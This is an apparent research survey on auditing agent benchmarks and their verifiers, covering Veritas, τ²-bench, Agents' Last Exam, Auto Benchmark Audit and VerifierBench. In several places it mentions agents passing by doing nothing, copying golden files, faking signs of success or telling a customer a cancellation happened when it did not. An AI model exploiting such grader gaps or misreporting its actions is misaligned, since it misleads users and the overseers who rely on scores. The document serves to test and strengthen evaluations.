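In the audited τ²-bench tasks, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a bank. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Each task has a reference solution, a list of actions that might, for example, book a return flight with one free bag. A program can turn this list into test runs for which the right verdict is known in advance.

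| Test run | How the program makes it | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Carries out the list unchanged | Books the flight with one bag | Pass |
| No-op | Takes no action | Books nothing | Fail |
| Near-miss | Removes one action or slightly changes one value | Books the flight with two bags | Fail |
| Valid variant | Adds a harmless action | Looks up the customer's profile again, then books the flight with one bag | Pass |

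Veritas also created wrong runs by editing runs that agents had produced. In one banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate on her card fee, and the agent has to verify her identity. Veritas took a correct run and removed only the call that logged the identity check and the result of that call. The customer still gives her date of birth and address in the conversation, but the database has no record of a check, so the official verifier correctly fails the run.

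Other benchmarks supply the reference as a script that produces the finished files. For these, Veritas ran the whole script, none of it, only the first three quarters, or everything except the last line that had an effect. It also ran the whole script and then damaged one of the finished files.

### The five gates

A correct verifier can still give an unexpected verdict if the test artifact is badly made or the researchers installed the benchmark incorrectly. *Veritas* uses five gates to rule out such causes.

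1. **The reference passes.** If the official verifier rejects the reference solution, the researchers exclude the task. They attribute the rejection to their own installation and do not count it as a defect.
2. **The suite contains both passes and fails.** The verifier must accept some of the test artifacts and reject others. This exposes a verifier that gives every artifact the same verdict.
3. **Deleting a check changes a verdict.** The researchers remove one check from the verifier and run the artifacts again. In the invoice task, removing the check on the grand total should let the workbook with 43,810.00 pass. If no verdict changes, the suite has no artifact that tests that check.
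4. **A person settles every mismatch.** When a verdict differs from the intended one, someone decides whether the artifact or the verifier is at fault. The researchers may not simply drop the case.
5. **Three runs agree.** The researchers run the verifier on the same artifacts three times, and no verdict may change.

The researchers ran all five gates on τ²-bench and on SWE-bench Verified, where two of 140 tasks dropped out because their verdicts changed between runs. They did not delete checks or repeat runs on two command-line benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science.

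Requiring the reference to pass can exclude many tasks. On Terminal-Bench, half of the 66 tasks went untested because the reference failed on 22, it produced no verdict on ten, and one task's environment did not build. Some of the excluded tasks may have real defects, since a verifier that wrongly rejects its own reference would look the same as a faulty installation.

### Damaged files that are still correct

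For Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the researchers damaged files with six simple operators, chosen according to file type. The last column of the table gives invented cases where the damage would be harmless.

| Operator | Damage | When the file could still be correct |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Multiplies the first number by 1.1 | The number is the running time in a log |
| C2 | Removes a field or record | The field is optional |
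| C3 | Cuts the file to 90% of its size | The last tenth contains only comments |
| C4 | Changes one comparison or logical value in a program, such as >= to > | The two values are never equal |
| C5 | Empties the file | The task does not require that file |
| C6 | Multiplies a number or an array by 10 (TB-Science only) | Only the relative sizes matter |

One TB-Science task requires a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The C4 operator changed "slope <= 0.0" to "slope < 0.0" in the reference program. The two conditions differ only when the slope is zero, and the changed program still passed the official test.

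A damaged file could still be correct, so the researchers ran the official tests on every cut or damaged artifact, set aside those that were effectively the same as the reference, and examined the others that passed by hand.

| Result | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the official tests | 89 | 100 |
| Passed, and the same as the reference in effect | 15 | 18 |
| Passed, and different but still met every requirement | 19 | 23 |
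| Passed, but violated a requirement | 10 | 5 |
| All cut or damaged artifacts | 133 | 146 |

If the researchers had counted every pass as a false acceptance, they would have reported 90 errors instead of 15. The 15 real errors affected six Terminal-Bench tasks and three TB-Science tasks.

Nobody examined the 189 artifacts that failed. If a damaged file was still correct but an overly strict test rejected it, the rejection looked right and the error went unnoticed. The method was therefore much better at finding false acceptances than false rejections on these two benchmarks.

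DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, had a similar problem. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each correct solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. Removing a single line instead raised the count to 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation, so the researchers reported only the figure of 36.

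### 723 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks, such as extracting figures from a company's annual report, drawn from professional work in 55 fields. Each type of task has its own grading program, called an evaluator, which returns a score from 0 to 1. Before a task enters the benchmark, engineers test it, and a committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct and that the evaluator's limits are neither too strict nor too loose.

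The audit covered about 43,000 lines of evaluator code for 82 public tasks that can run without a screen. A language-model agent, which the paper calls the auditor, read each evaluator and listed the points where its verdict would change. For each point, the auditor wrote a near-miss that should fail and a valid variant that should pass. It also reported suspected defects.

The researchers then discarded any report that cited code that didn't exist. A second model, which saw only the report and the code, tried to refute the report, for example by showing that the auditor had misread the code, that another check would catch the error or that the behaviour was intended. Any doubt counted as a refutation. When a surviving report could be turned into a concrete solution, the researchers ran that solution through the real evaluator.

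| Stage | Suspected defects |
|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 723 |
| Cited code that exists | 715 |
| Survived the second model | 158 |
| Executed | 70 |
| – Confirmed | 36 |
| – Refuted by the run | 2 |
| – Failed to run | 1 |
| – Inconclusive | 31 |

The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks, or 33%. Including the unconfirmed reports that the second model did not reject brings the total to 62 tasks, or 76%.

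The figure of 27 tasks is firmer than the figure of 62 because the researchers have an artifact for each of the 27 that the real evaluator scored wrongly. The 62 depends partly on two models' reading of the code. Of the 38 executed reports with a clear result, 36 were right, which suggests that many of the others are right too. But the researchers could execute only reports that described a definite wrong or right solution, and vaguer reports may be less reliable.

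The filter may also have discarded real defects. Of the reports it rejected, the second model rejected 83% because it judged the behaviour intended or the severity overstated, and only 4% because the auditor had invented numbers or misread code. For example, if an evaluator's author meant it to compare only totals, it would still pass wrong work.

As a control, the researchers gave the auditor one correct verifier and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported nothing on the correct verifier and found the planted defect, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it misses defects.

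### Why 31 tests were inconclusive

To show that an evaluator misses an error, the researchers compare the scores of a wrong artifact and the reference. If both score 1.0, the evaluator deducted nothing for the error. In the 31 inconclusive cases, the reference scored less than 1.0 in the researchers' environment.

Suppose an evaluator gives 0.6 for a report's format and 0.4 for its figures, but the check on the figures needs a software package that the researchers have not installed. The reference answer and a report with wrong figures then both score 0.6. The evaluator might have caught the wrong figures with the package installed, so the equal scores don't show that it is unreliable.

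The design of Agents' Last Exam makes correct and incorrect work more likely to receive the same score. According to Sun and colleagues, its evaluators most often use hard gates, and most also return zero if a required reference file is missing.

The low reference scores could also indicate evaluator defects. An evaluator that rejects its own reference solution in the benchmark's official environment is wrong. The benchmark's developers could settle the 31 cases by running the same solutions in that environment.

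### Transactions without customers

One evaluator in Agents' Last Exam grades a data pipeline, a program that cleans raw records and loads them into a table. The evaluator compares only five counts and accepts "unknown customer" for every transaction.

A small invented example shows how the counts can be right when the customers are missing. The raw data have five rows. One is a duplicate and one has no amount, so a correct pipeline loads these three transactions:

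| Transaction | Amount | Correct customer | Customer in the faulty table |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | £40 | Harlow | Unknown |
| T2 | £25 | Mercer | Unknown |
| T3 | £60 | Harlow | Unknown |

If the evaluator counts the rows read, duplicates removed, rows rejected, rows loaded and refunds, it gets 5, 1, 1, 3 and 0 for both the correct pipeline and the faulty one. The faulty table is useless for billing because it does not show that Harlow owes £100 and Mercer owes £25.

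An agent could make this mistake without trying to cheat. If one file has customer numbers such as "0042" and another has "42", no transaction matches a customer, and a program might label every transaction unknown.

Rejecting tables with unknown customers would fix only this case, because a table that swapped Harlow and Mercer would still pass. Comparing each customer's total would catch that swap but would miss a swap between two transactions of the same amount. The safest check looks up each transaction by its number and checks its customer against the expected one, as a typed comparison does for invoice fields.

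The simple damage operators might have made this evaluator look sound, because removing a record changes the number of rows loaded and the evaluator would reject the damaged table. The auditor found the gap by reading the code and looking for what the five counts leave out.

### More lenient than strict

Of the 158 reports that remained after the second model's screening, 91 describe an evaluator that is too lenient and 29 one that is too strict. Another 19 describe a missing check that the task requires, 14 a crash or undefined behaviour, and five inconsistent results. Missing checks also let wrong work pass, so 110 of the 158 (70%) concern false acceptance.

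One of the lenient evaluators grades a medical survival analysis. It searches the text of the agent's script for five patterns but never runs the script, and a single line of code that does nothing can contain all five. A solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers passes.

Another evaluator grades a list of genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. It calculates precision over the true genes only, so listing wrong genes doesn't lower the score. If an agent listed 5,000 genes, including all 100 correct ones, its real precision would be 2%, but the evaluator would report no error.

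One evaluator makes the opposite error, giving a score of zero to standard syntax for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computer clusters. *Veritas* does not identify which of these examples, including the data pipeline, the researchers confirmed by running them.

The ratio of 91 to 29 may overstate how much more common lenient faults are. A missing check is fairly easy to notice in the code, but finding an overly strict one requires thinking of a correct solution that the evaluator's author did not foresee. The audit by Dong and colleagues, which examined only failed runs, had the opposite bias.

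### Near-misses and no-ops in τ²-bench

The official τ²-bench verifier can compare the final database with the one the reference solution produces, check that the agent made certain calls, and search the agent's messages for required text. Each task specifies which of these checks count. The researchers derived test runs for 146 tasks and executed them all.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Every verdict was right | 89 |
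| The no-op failed, but at least one near-miss passed | 33 |
| The no-op passed the database comparison | 24 |

The verifiers did not reject any valid variants. On the 33 tasks where they accepted at least one near-miss, they caught an average of 53% of each task's near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step or got one value slightly wrong would pass about half the time on those tasks.

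The paper does not explain what the near-misses that the verifiers failed to catch had in common. A skipped step, such as looking something up before answering, might leave no trace in the database. Such a run is wrong only if the step was needed, so these cases are less clear than a booking with the wrong number of bags.

The 24 tasks where the no-op passed the comparison are all airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. For instance, when a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing.

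One of the 24 tasks also requires certain information in the agent's messages. The other 23 have no further check, so an agent that did nothing would pass them and score about 16% on the 146 tasks. An agent that wrongly cancelled the reservation would fail these 23 tasks, but one that left it in place and told the customer it was cancelled would pass.

τ²-bench has a component that could catch the false message, in which a model judges statements about the conversation, but no task counts it towards the score. The developers had already repaired the original τ-bench after outside audits.

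### What certification proves

*Veritas* calls a task certified if its test artifacts pass the gates run on that benchmark. In τ²-bench, the certified tasks are the 89 on which every verdict was right. Certification proves only that the verifier separated the correct and incorrect artifacts the researchers tried, so it could still misjudge other artifacts an agent might produce.

Each near-miss in τ²-bench changes one action, so the near-misses do not cover everything an agent might say. On a certified task, an agent could book the right flight and then tell the customer the wrong cancellation rule. The database would match the reference, and a search for required text would not detect the error.

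These results are also not the error rates *a* and *b* needed to correct a recorded score. The 53% describes program-generated near-misses, which may not resemble agents' mistakes. If agents seldom make such mistakes, the effect on their scores is small. To measure *a*, people would need to examine a random sample of agents' wrong results and count how many the verifier passed.

### A model judge with a 5% tolerance

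*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well agents use real tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. It criticises benchmarks in which a model judge scores a whole answer at once, because wordy answers may score differently from short correct ones. Its own judge instead compares an answer with a list of separate factual claims.

All 500 tasks that *Veritas* audited use the same judge and the same instructions, which allow numbers to be up to 5% off. If the expected value is 250, an answer of 260 (4% off) should pass and 265 (6% off) should fail. The researchers tested values on both sides of the limit, along with other inputs whose right verdict they knew.

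| Input to the judge | Right result | Tasks with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The expected claims, word for word | Pass | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Fail | 40 |
| The same input twice | The same verdict both times | 72 |

The judge made mistakes on both sides of the 5% limit, so being too strict or too lenient cannot alone explain them. A judge that applied a 3% tolerance, for example, would wrongly reject the numbers that were 4% off but never accept those that were 6% off. The true error rates for numbers may be higher than the table suggests, because the paper does not say how many of the 500 tasks have numerical answers.

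Inconsistency probably causes some of the errors. The researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, which should remove most randomness, but its verdict still changed on 72 tasks (14%) when it was given the same input again. Scale AI's judge also gave three identical files different scores. Breaking an answer into separate claims evidently does not remove this inconsistency.

The judge rejected 47 correct paraphrases, but it also failed to accept the expected claims in their original words on 25 tasks. The change of wording may therefore explain only about 22 of the 47 rejections, and some of those 22 may be due to chance.

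The judge could find the number in the answer and leave a program to apply the tolerance. The program would calculate that 260 differs from 250 by 4% and accept it. The judge could still pick out the wrong number.

### Changes since the audit

*Veritas* publishes the defects so that developers can repair them. The developers of Agents' Last Exam do not appear to have replied, but the set of public tasks has changed. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre that co-leads the benchmark, put the total at 152 in July. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a current leaderboard from a company that helped fund the benchmark, has 122.

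The leaderboard does not explain the reduction or mention the audit. The developers had always planned to replace public tasks regularly to limit leaks, so the reduction may be unrelated to the audit. It is unclear how many of the 27 tasks with confirmed defects remain.

The best agent on the new set, running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, completes 45.9% of the tasks. The best agent in the June paper completed 24.0%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the tasks have changed. Any remaining faulty evaluators could also have passed wrong work in either set.

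The developers could measure this effect without rerunning the agents by grading the same saved outputs with the old and repaired evaluators, which would show how many passes were wrong. Sun and colleagues prefer graders written in code partly because anyone with an agent's saved output can rerun them. Outsiders can regrade only the public tasks, since the benchmark keeps about nine tenths of its tasks private.

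## Checklists and automated auditors for whole benchmarks

Testing a checker with known right and wrong answers, as *Veritas* does, requires a working copy of the benchmark and a set of test runs for every task. People can also find many faults by reading the instruction, the golden file and the checker's code side by side. Researchers have written a checklist for people to follow when doing this and, more recently, have built auditing programs that use language models.

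### Task validity and outcome validity

The best-known checklist is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, then wrote 43 items for developers to check. Of these, 20 cover grading, 10 cover task setup, and 13 cover how developers report results.

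The checklist is based on two definitions. A task is valid if agents with the ability it targets can solve it and agents without that ability can't. An outcome is valid if the grader's result correctly indicates whether the agent succeeded.

In the invoice task, an agent might find the golden workbook on its machine and copy it. The verifier rightly passes the copy because it is correct, but the agent never read an invoice, so the task is not valid. A scan too blurred for anyone to read also makes the task invalid, because even a capable agent fails. If the verifier passes a workbook with the wrong total, the outcome is not valid. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, gives an example from WebArena in which a model judge missed that 45 plus 8 is not 63.

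### Items for file and data checkers

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has items on matching text and matching an environment's final state that apply to office files, though it has no separate part for them. The table restates the most relevant items and gives faults they could expose in the invoice task.

| Item | Possible fault in the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Text matching accepts equivalent expressions | The checker rejects "£48,310" because it expects "48,310.00" |
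| Text matching handles negation | The memo states that Harlow is not the largest creditor, and the checker finds "Harlow" |
| Listing every possible answer does not pass | The memo names all the suppliers |
| The expected results include every state a successful agent could reach | The checker rejects rows sorted by date |
| The checker looks at irrelevant states as well as relevant ones | The agent adds an eleventh invoice and passes |
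| Someone has verified the expected answers | The golden workbook has the wrong total |
| An automatic solver can complete every task | One PDF is missing from the folder |
| The developers report the score of a trivial agent | The untouched folder earns four marks out of eight |

No item mentions formulas, stored values or number formats. A reviewer of a spreadsheet benchmark has to think of those faults without help.

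Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, giving each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure how the flaws affected scores, and found that WebArena's loose matching and untested model judge inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

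In OSWorld, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure can be right only if the agent would have solved all 13 tasks on the old websites.

A benchmark can satisfy a checklist item and still be flawed. Experts reviewed the evaluators in Agents' Last Exam, yet *Veritas* confirmed defects in a third of the tasks it audited there. Developers also assess their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark paper on scientific research tasks, goes through the checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Such self-assessments help readers, but developers who overlooked a fault while writing a checker may overlook it again when they fill in the checklist.

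### The agent that did nothing

The checklist's best-known finding concerns τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench that *Veritas* audited. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. As in τ²-bench, refusing and doing nothing leave the database in the same state, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

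A few other tasks required only that certain text from the database appear in the agent's answer. An agent that printed the whole database would pass those too, which raised the score an agent could get without doing any real work to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance. This is true of the empty agent, but a real agent's score was not inflated by the same amount, because an agent that looked up the ticket, read the airline's policy and refused deserved its pass. The checker could not distinguish that agent from one that had crashed. Reporting a trivial agent's score, as the checklist recommends, would have revealed the problem before anyone compared models.

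Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released a new version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, one of the developers. The project's documentation, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes, in which the developers removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. Sierra describes the fixes as contributions from the benchmark's users. The documentation credits the analysis behind them to a separate study, SABER, and does not mention the empty agent.

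The empty agent still seems to pass some tasks after the March release, since *Veritas* found 23 such passes in an audit that included banking tasks, which that release added. The original figure of 38% corresponds to 19 of 50 tasks. Some repairs may have increased the number of these passes, because removing a task's last expected action makes it passable without any action.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a university leaderboard for agents, also lists known problems in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL offers the other 26 as a clean subset. Some of the excluded answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others included cancellations that the policy forbids.

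Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 tasks from four families of benchmarks, including τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas. The experts disagreed with the automatic evaluator on 92 of the tasks (18.5%).

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Applying a checklist to each benchmark takes expert time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system, Auto Benchmark Audit, in which agents do most of the reading.

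A collector agent downloads the benchmark's code and data, then writes a script that lists each task's instruction, reference answer, supporting files and grading code in a standard form. An auditor agent then opens those files, one task at a time, and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. Each finding must cite the file that supports it, explain how the fault could affect a result and suggest a repair.

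The auditor also rates how serious each fault is, using a thought experiment in which five competent developers in the field receive the instruction without the tests. If most would produce work that passes the tests, there is no fault, however hard the task is. A fault is minor if a developer could work out the missing information with some effort. It is major if no amount of expertise would supply that information, or if the tests check for something other than the requested work.

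Requiring findings to cite a file makes them quick to check, but they can still be wrong. In the *Veritas* audit, a second model rejected most of the reports even though nearly all of them cited real code.

The system has two modes. In static mode, the auditor reads only the benchmark itself. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and the test results, which can reveal, for example, that a required package was missing when the task ran. The main audit used static mode with Claude Opus 4.7, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it cost about $0.60 per task. Even at $0.80 per task, auditing all 369 OSWorld tasks would cost about $295, which must be a tiny fraction of the cost of XLANG Lab's two-month repair. But the audit produces only a list of suspected faults, which people still have to check and repair.

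### Results for office and data benchmarks

Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Professional and economic tasks had a higher rate of major faults (38.4%), and mathematics had the lowest (13.2%).

The table shows the benchmarks closest to office and data work. The counts are the auditor's reports, before any human review.

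| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 108 | 44 (40.7%) | 47 (43.5%) |
| GDPval | Professional deliverables | 220 | 80 (36.4%) | 95 (43.2%) |
| OfficeQA Pro | Questions about documents | 133 | 42 (31.6%) | 38 (28.6%) |
| DABstep | Data analysis in several steps | 450 | 120 (26.7%) | 107 (23.8%) |
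| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop applications | 369 | 60 (16.3%) | 75 (20.3%) |
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 50 | 7 (14.0%) | 9 (18.0%) |

Two findings from Toolathlon show how much the reports vary in quality. One task asks for three researchers who work in Hong Kong on a particular topic, but the evaluator checks for only two names. One of them is Lei Zhang, a very common name, so a researcher called Lei Zhang at any university would pass. A human reviewer judged this finding partly right.

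The other task asks the agent to fill in a spreadsheet with sources for 20 AI models, preferring official websites. The auditor found that the reference answer for one model was a link to a private individual's copy of the code, and concluded that an agent following the instruction could not pass. The reviewer disagreed, and Wang and colleagues present the case as a false alarm.

### How often experts agreed

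Reviewers estimated the rate of false alarms by examining 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, including GDPval, Finance Agent, Toolathlon and OSWorld. They fully agreed with 73% of these findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. Of 30 minor findings, they fully agreed with 63% and at least partly agreed with 83%. The sample of major findings is small, so the 95% interval for the 73% figure runs from about 60% to 83%. Wang and colleagues do not give separate rates for the office benchmarks.

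If the 73% held for OSWorld, about 44 of the 60 tasks would have major faults. That is 12% of the benchmark, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10%. The similarity is encouraging, but the two audits may have flagged different tasks, and the 12% excludes tasks whose faults the auditor missed.

Wang and colleagues estimated how many faults the auditor misses by checking it against 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark, had already proposed repairs for. In trajectory mode, the auditor identified the same cause as the maintainers for 14 of them (67%) and came close on three more. There is no comparable test for office files, where finding a fault may require opening a workbook in Excel.

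*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* explains why an auditor should have to identify the cause of a defect. There, GPT-5.4 found 35–60% of known defects in software benchmarks when it had to name the right cause. Counting every defective task that an auditor flagged for any reason overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. An auditor that flags many tasks can flag defective ones by chance. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 41% of all tasks, and flagging the same share at random would also catch about 41% of the defective ones.

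The auditor's two modes also differ fairly often. On average across eight benchmarks, static mode rated as major only 53% of the major faults that trajectory mode reported. Wang and colleagues consider this a substantial overlap, but a team without recorded runs would miss, or rate as less serious, nearly half of those faults.

### Scores and rankings without the flagged tasks

Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks that publish per-task results. The largest rise was about 12.8 percentage points, on DABstep, when Wang and colleagues removed tasks with major or minor faults.

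Faulty grading may explain only part of the 12.8-point rise in scores. Static mode flagged half of DABstep's tasks. If trajectory mode also flagged half, agents scored about 26 points lower on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Questions with many steps leave more room for ambiguity, but they are also harder, so removing them would raise scores even if every checker were perfect.

Repairing faulty tasks gives a better estimate than removing them, because the hard ones stay in the benchmark. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks and repaired them. Scores then rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, so the defects had been lowering agents' scores.

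The evidence on how faulty tasks affect rankings is mixed. When Wang and colleagues removed all flagged tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, some leading agents moved by up to seven places. After the repair by Buchanan and colleagues, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, about what would result if 12 of the 19 agents moved two places each. Faulty tasks therefore seem to matter more for ordering close competitors than for telling strong agents from weak ones.

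A company could misuse a published list of flagged tasks by dropping those its agent fails, keeping those it passes and advertising the higher score. Wang and colleagues publish the evidence for every finding so that others can contest such a choice.

### COBA and mismatched parts

Another auditing program, COBA, checks for contradictions within a task. It is part of *AgentSuite*, a platform presented at the ICML conference in 2026 that also contains tools for running benchmarks and audited versions of their tasks. COBA divides each task into four parts: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It then compares the parts using fixed rules and a language model.

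In the invoice task, the request might specify a one-page memo while the scoring rules require two pages. The expected answer might include an invoice that is missing from the agent's folder. A reviewer who checks each part separately can miss such faults because each part could look reasonable on its own.

The summary of *AgentSuite* states that COBA "closely matches expert human reviewers" and finds faults that people struggle to catch. The summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it provides no basis for ranking COBA against Auto Benchmark Audit.

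Benchmark tools also need to be checked. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares the stated behavior of benchmark tools with their actual behavior. It confirmed seven defects in 34 tools that are supposed to change records, across four benchmarks. In a clinical benchmark, one tool returns a message saying that it has written to a patient's record, but it never writes anything. The grader accepts that message as evidence, so an agent can succeed without changing any record.

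None of the reference solutions in τ²-bench use the defective parts of its tools. An automatic solver that followed those solutions would therefore complete every task without finding the defects, but an agent that took another route might encounter them.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Finds most easily | Check on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Experts, source code and a working environment for experiments | Weak grading methods and shortcuts that affect many tasks | Experiments that measure the effect on scores |
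| Auto Benchmark Audit | Source code, data and a language model, with recorded runs for trajectory mode | Unclear instructions and tests that do not match them | Human review of a sample, and comparison with known repairs |
| COBA | The four parts of each task and a language model | Contradictions between the parts | Comparison with experts, without published rates |

The checklist is the most useful of the three while developers are still choosing a grading method, because one change at that stage can prevent the same fault in hundreds of tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried it on CVE-Bench, a security benchmark under development. CVE-Bench had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever the word SLEEP appeared in a database log, whether or not the command had run. This fault alone had inflated scores by 32.5%.

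The automated auditors are better suited to finished benchmarks with many individually written tasks. People still have to decide whether an instruction is really unclear. When a finding describes an answer that is definitely right or wrong, someone can confirm or reject the finding by running that answer through the checker.

### Three faults in one spreadsheet task

Suppose a workbook lists 40 orders. Three order numbers appear twice, because the supplier later corrected the amounts. The instruction is: "Remove the duplicate orders and put the total in H2." The task has three faults:

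- The instruction does not specify which copy to keep. Keeping the first copies gives a total of £9,400, and keeping the corrected ones gives £9,650.
- The annotator kept the corrected copies but typed 9,560 into the golden workbook.
- The checker reads G2, which contains the label "Total" in both the starting workbook and the golden one.

The table gives a reasonable guess at how each method would do if the task had only one of these faults.

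| Fault | Checklist | Auto Benchmark Audit | COBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Found if the reviewer thinks of both totals | Likely, since its main question is whether developers could tell what to do | Likely, by comparing the request with the expected answer |
| Wrong golden value | Found if someone recalculates the total | Found if the auditor recalculates it, or sees several agents fail with 9,650 | Found only if it recalculates the total from the orders |
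| Wrong range | Found at once by a do-nothing agent, which passes | Likely, by comparing the checker's code with the instruction | Likely, because the request names H2 and the scoring rule names G2 |

The wrong golden value is the hardest error to find by reading. The number 9,560 looks plausible, and nothing in the instruction or the checker's code contradicts it. To find the error, an auditor has to add up the orders.

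If the task has all three faults, the wrong range hides the other two. Every agent that leaves the label alone passes, so the recorded runs don't reveal a problem. Once the developers correct the range, the checker rejects both £9,400 and £9,650. They would then need to repeat the audit, correct the golden value and rewrite the instruction, as Shortcut's reviewers did for hundreds of SpreadsheetBench tasks.

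## VerifierBench: can models write the verifiers?

Developers who train agents want models to write verifiers, because training can use thousands of tasks and most tasks from real work come without a verifier. In October 2026 Yin and colleagues tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, VerifierBench, gives a model a task's instruction and environment but no reference solution. The model writes a program that returns pass or fail, and the researchers run it on correct and wrong solutions that the model has not seen.

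The 222 tasks come from six agent benchmarks. In 95 tasks, an agent has to call the right functions with the right arguments. Another 80 are called state tasks, such as changing an order or booking a flight. For most state tasks, the verifier receives a record of the agent's actions and can replay them to see the result. The remaining 47 tasks are software repairs. No task involves a document or a workbook.

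The average task has seven correct solutions and 15 wrong ones, with 4,993 solutions across all tasks. The correct ones are the reference solution and valid variants of it. Most of the wrong ones are ordinary failures, such as no-ops and near-misses, but 798 are attacks, such as faking a sign of success.

### Six checks on the source verifiers

A generated verifier can appear wrong when the fault lies in the test case or the benchmark's own verifier. Yin and colleagues therefore applied six checks to an initial 267 tasks.

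| Check | What the researchers did | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Ran the benchmark's verifier on every solution and compared its verdict with the intended one | A mislabelled solution or a faulty verifier |
| Repeatability | Ran it again from the same starting state | Verdicts that depend on chance |
| Provenance | Linked each verdict to exact versions of the solution and the verifier | Results from an outdated version |
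| Input-label consistency | Looked for solutions that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels | Cases that no verifier could get right |
| Trivial baselines | Tried verifiers that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference | A set of solutions with too little variety |
| Mutation testing | Altered one check in the verifier and looked for a changed verdict | A check that no solution tests |

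The input-label check matters for refusal tasks like those in τ²-bench, where a verifier that checks only the database cannot distinguish an agent that refused from one that did nothing. Replay, repeatability and mutation testing resemble the gates in *Veritas*, and three researchers worked on both studies.

Yin and colleagues excluded 45 tasks because of the checks. In 35 of them, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A test may be skipped when something it needs is missing. In the invoice task, for example, a test of the grand total might be skipped if the workbook has no total cell, and the agent would get credit for a total it never wrote.

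Two more Terminal-Bench verifiers had other faults. One opened a web page to check whether a script triggered an alert, and passed the page if the browser failed to start. The other gave different verdicts on the same solution. Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules on default values. In three software tasks, the grading code misread test output and gave full marks when a report contained no test results, so an unchanged program could pass.

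On the remaining 222 tasks, the benchmarks' verifiers agreed with the intended label of every solution. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not prove every label correct, since a label and a verifier can share a mistake.

### The score and the results

Let *T* be the number of tasks, *p*ᵢ the share of correct solutions to task *i* that the generated verifier accepts, and *n*ᵢ the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

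acceptance rate *P* = (100/*T*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

rejection rate *N* = (100/*T*) Σᵢ *n*ᵢ

balanced accuracy = (*P* + *N*)/2

normalised score = 2 × balanced accuracy − 100 = *P* + *N* − 100.

A crash or a missing verdict counts as a wrong verdict. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores 0. Under plain accuracy, a verifier that rejected everything would score about 69%, because about 69% of the solutions are wrong.

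If every solution gets a verdict, the normalised score divided by 100 equals 1 − *a* − *b*. Checker errors multiply the true gap between two agents' scores by this factor. With a checker that scores 62, a true gap of ten points would be measured as about six.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
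| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
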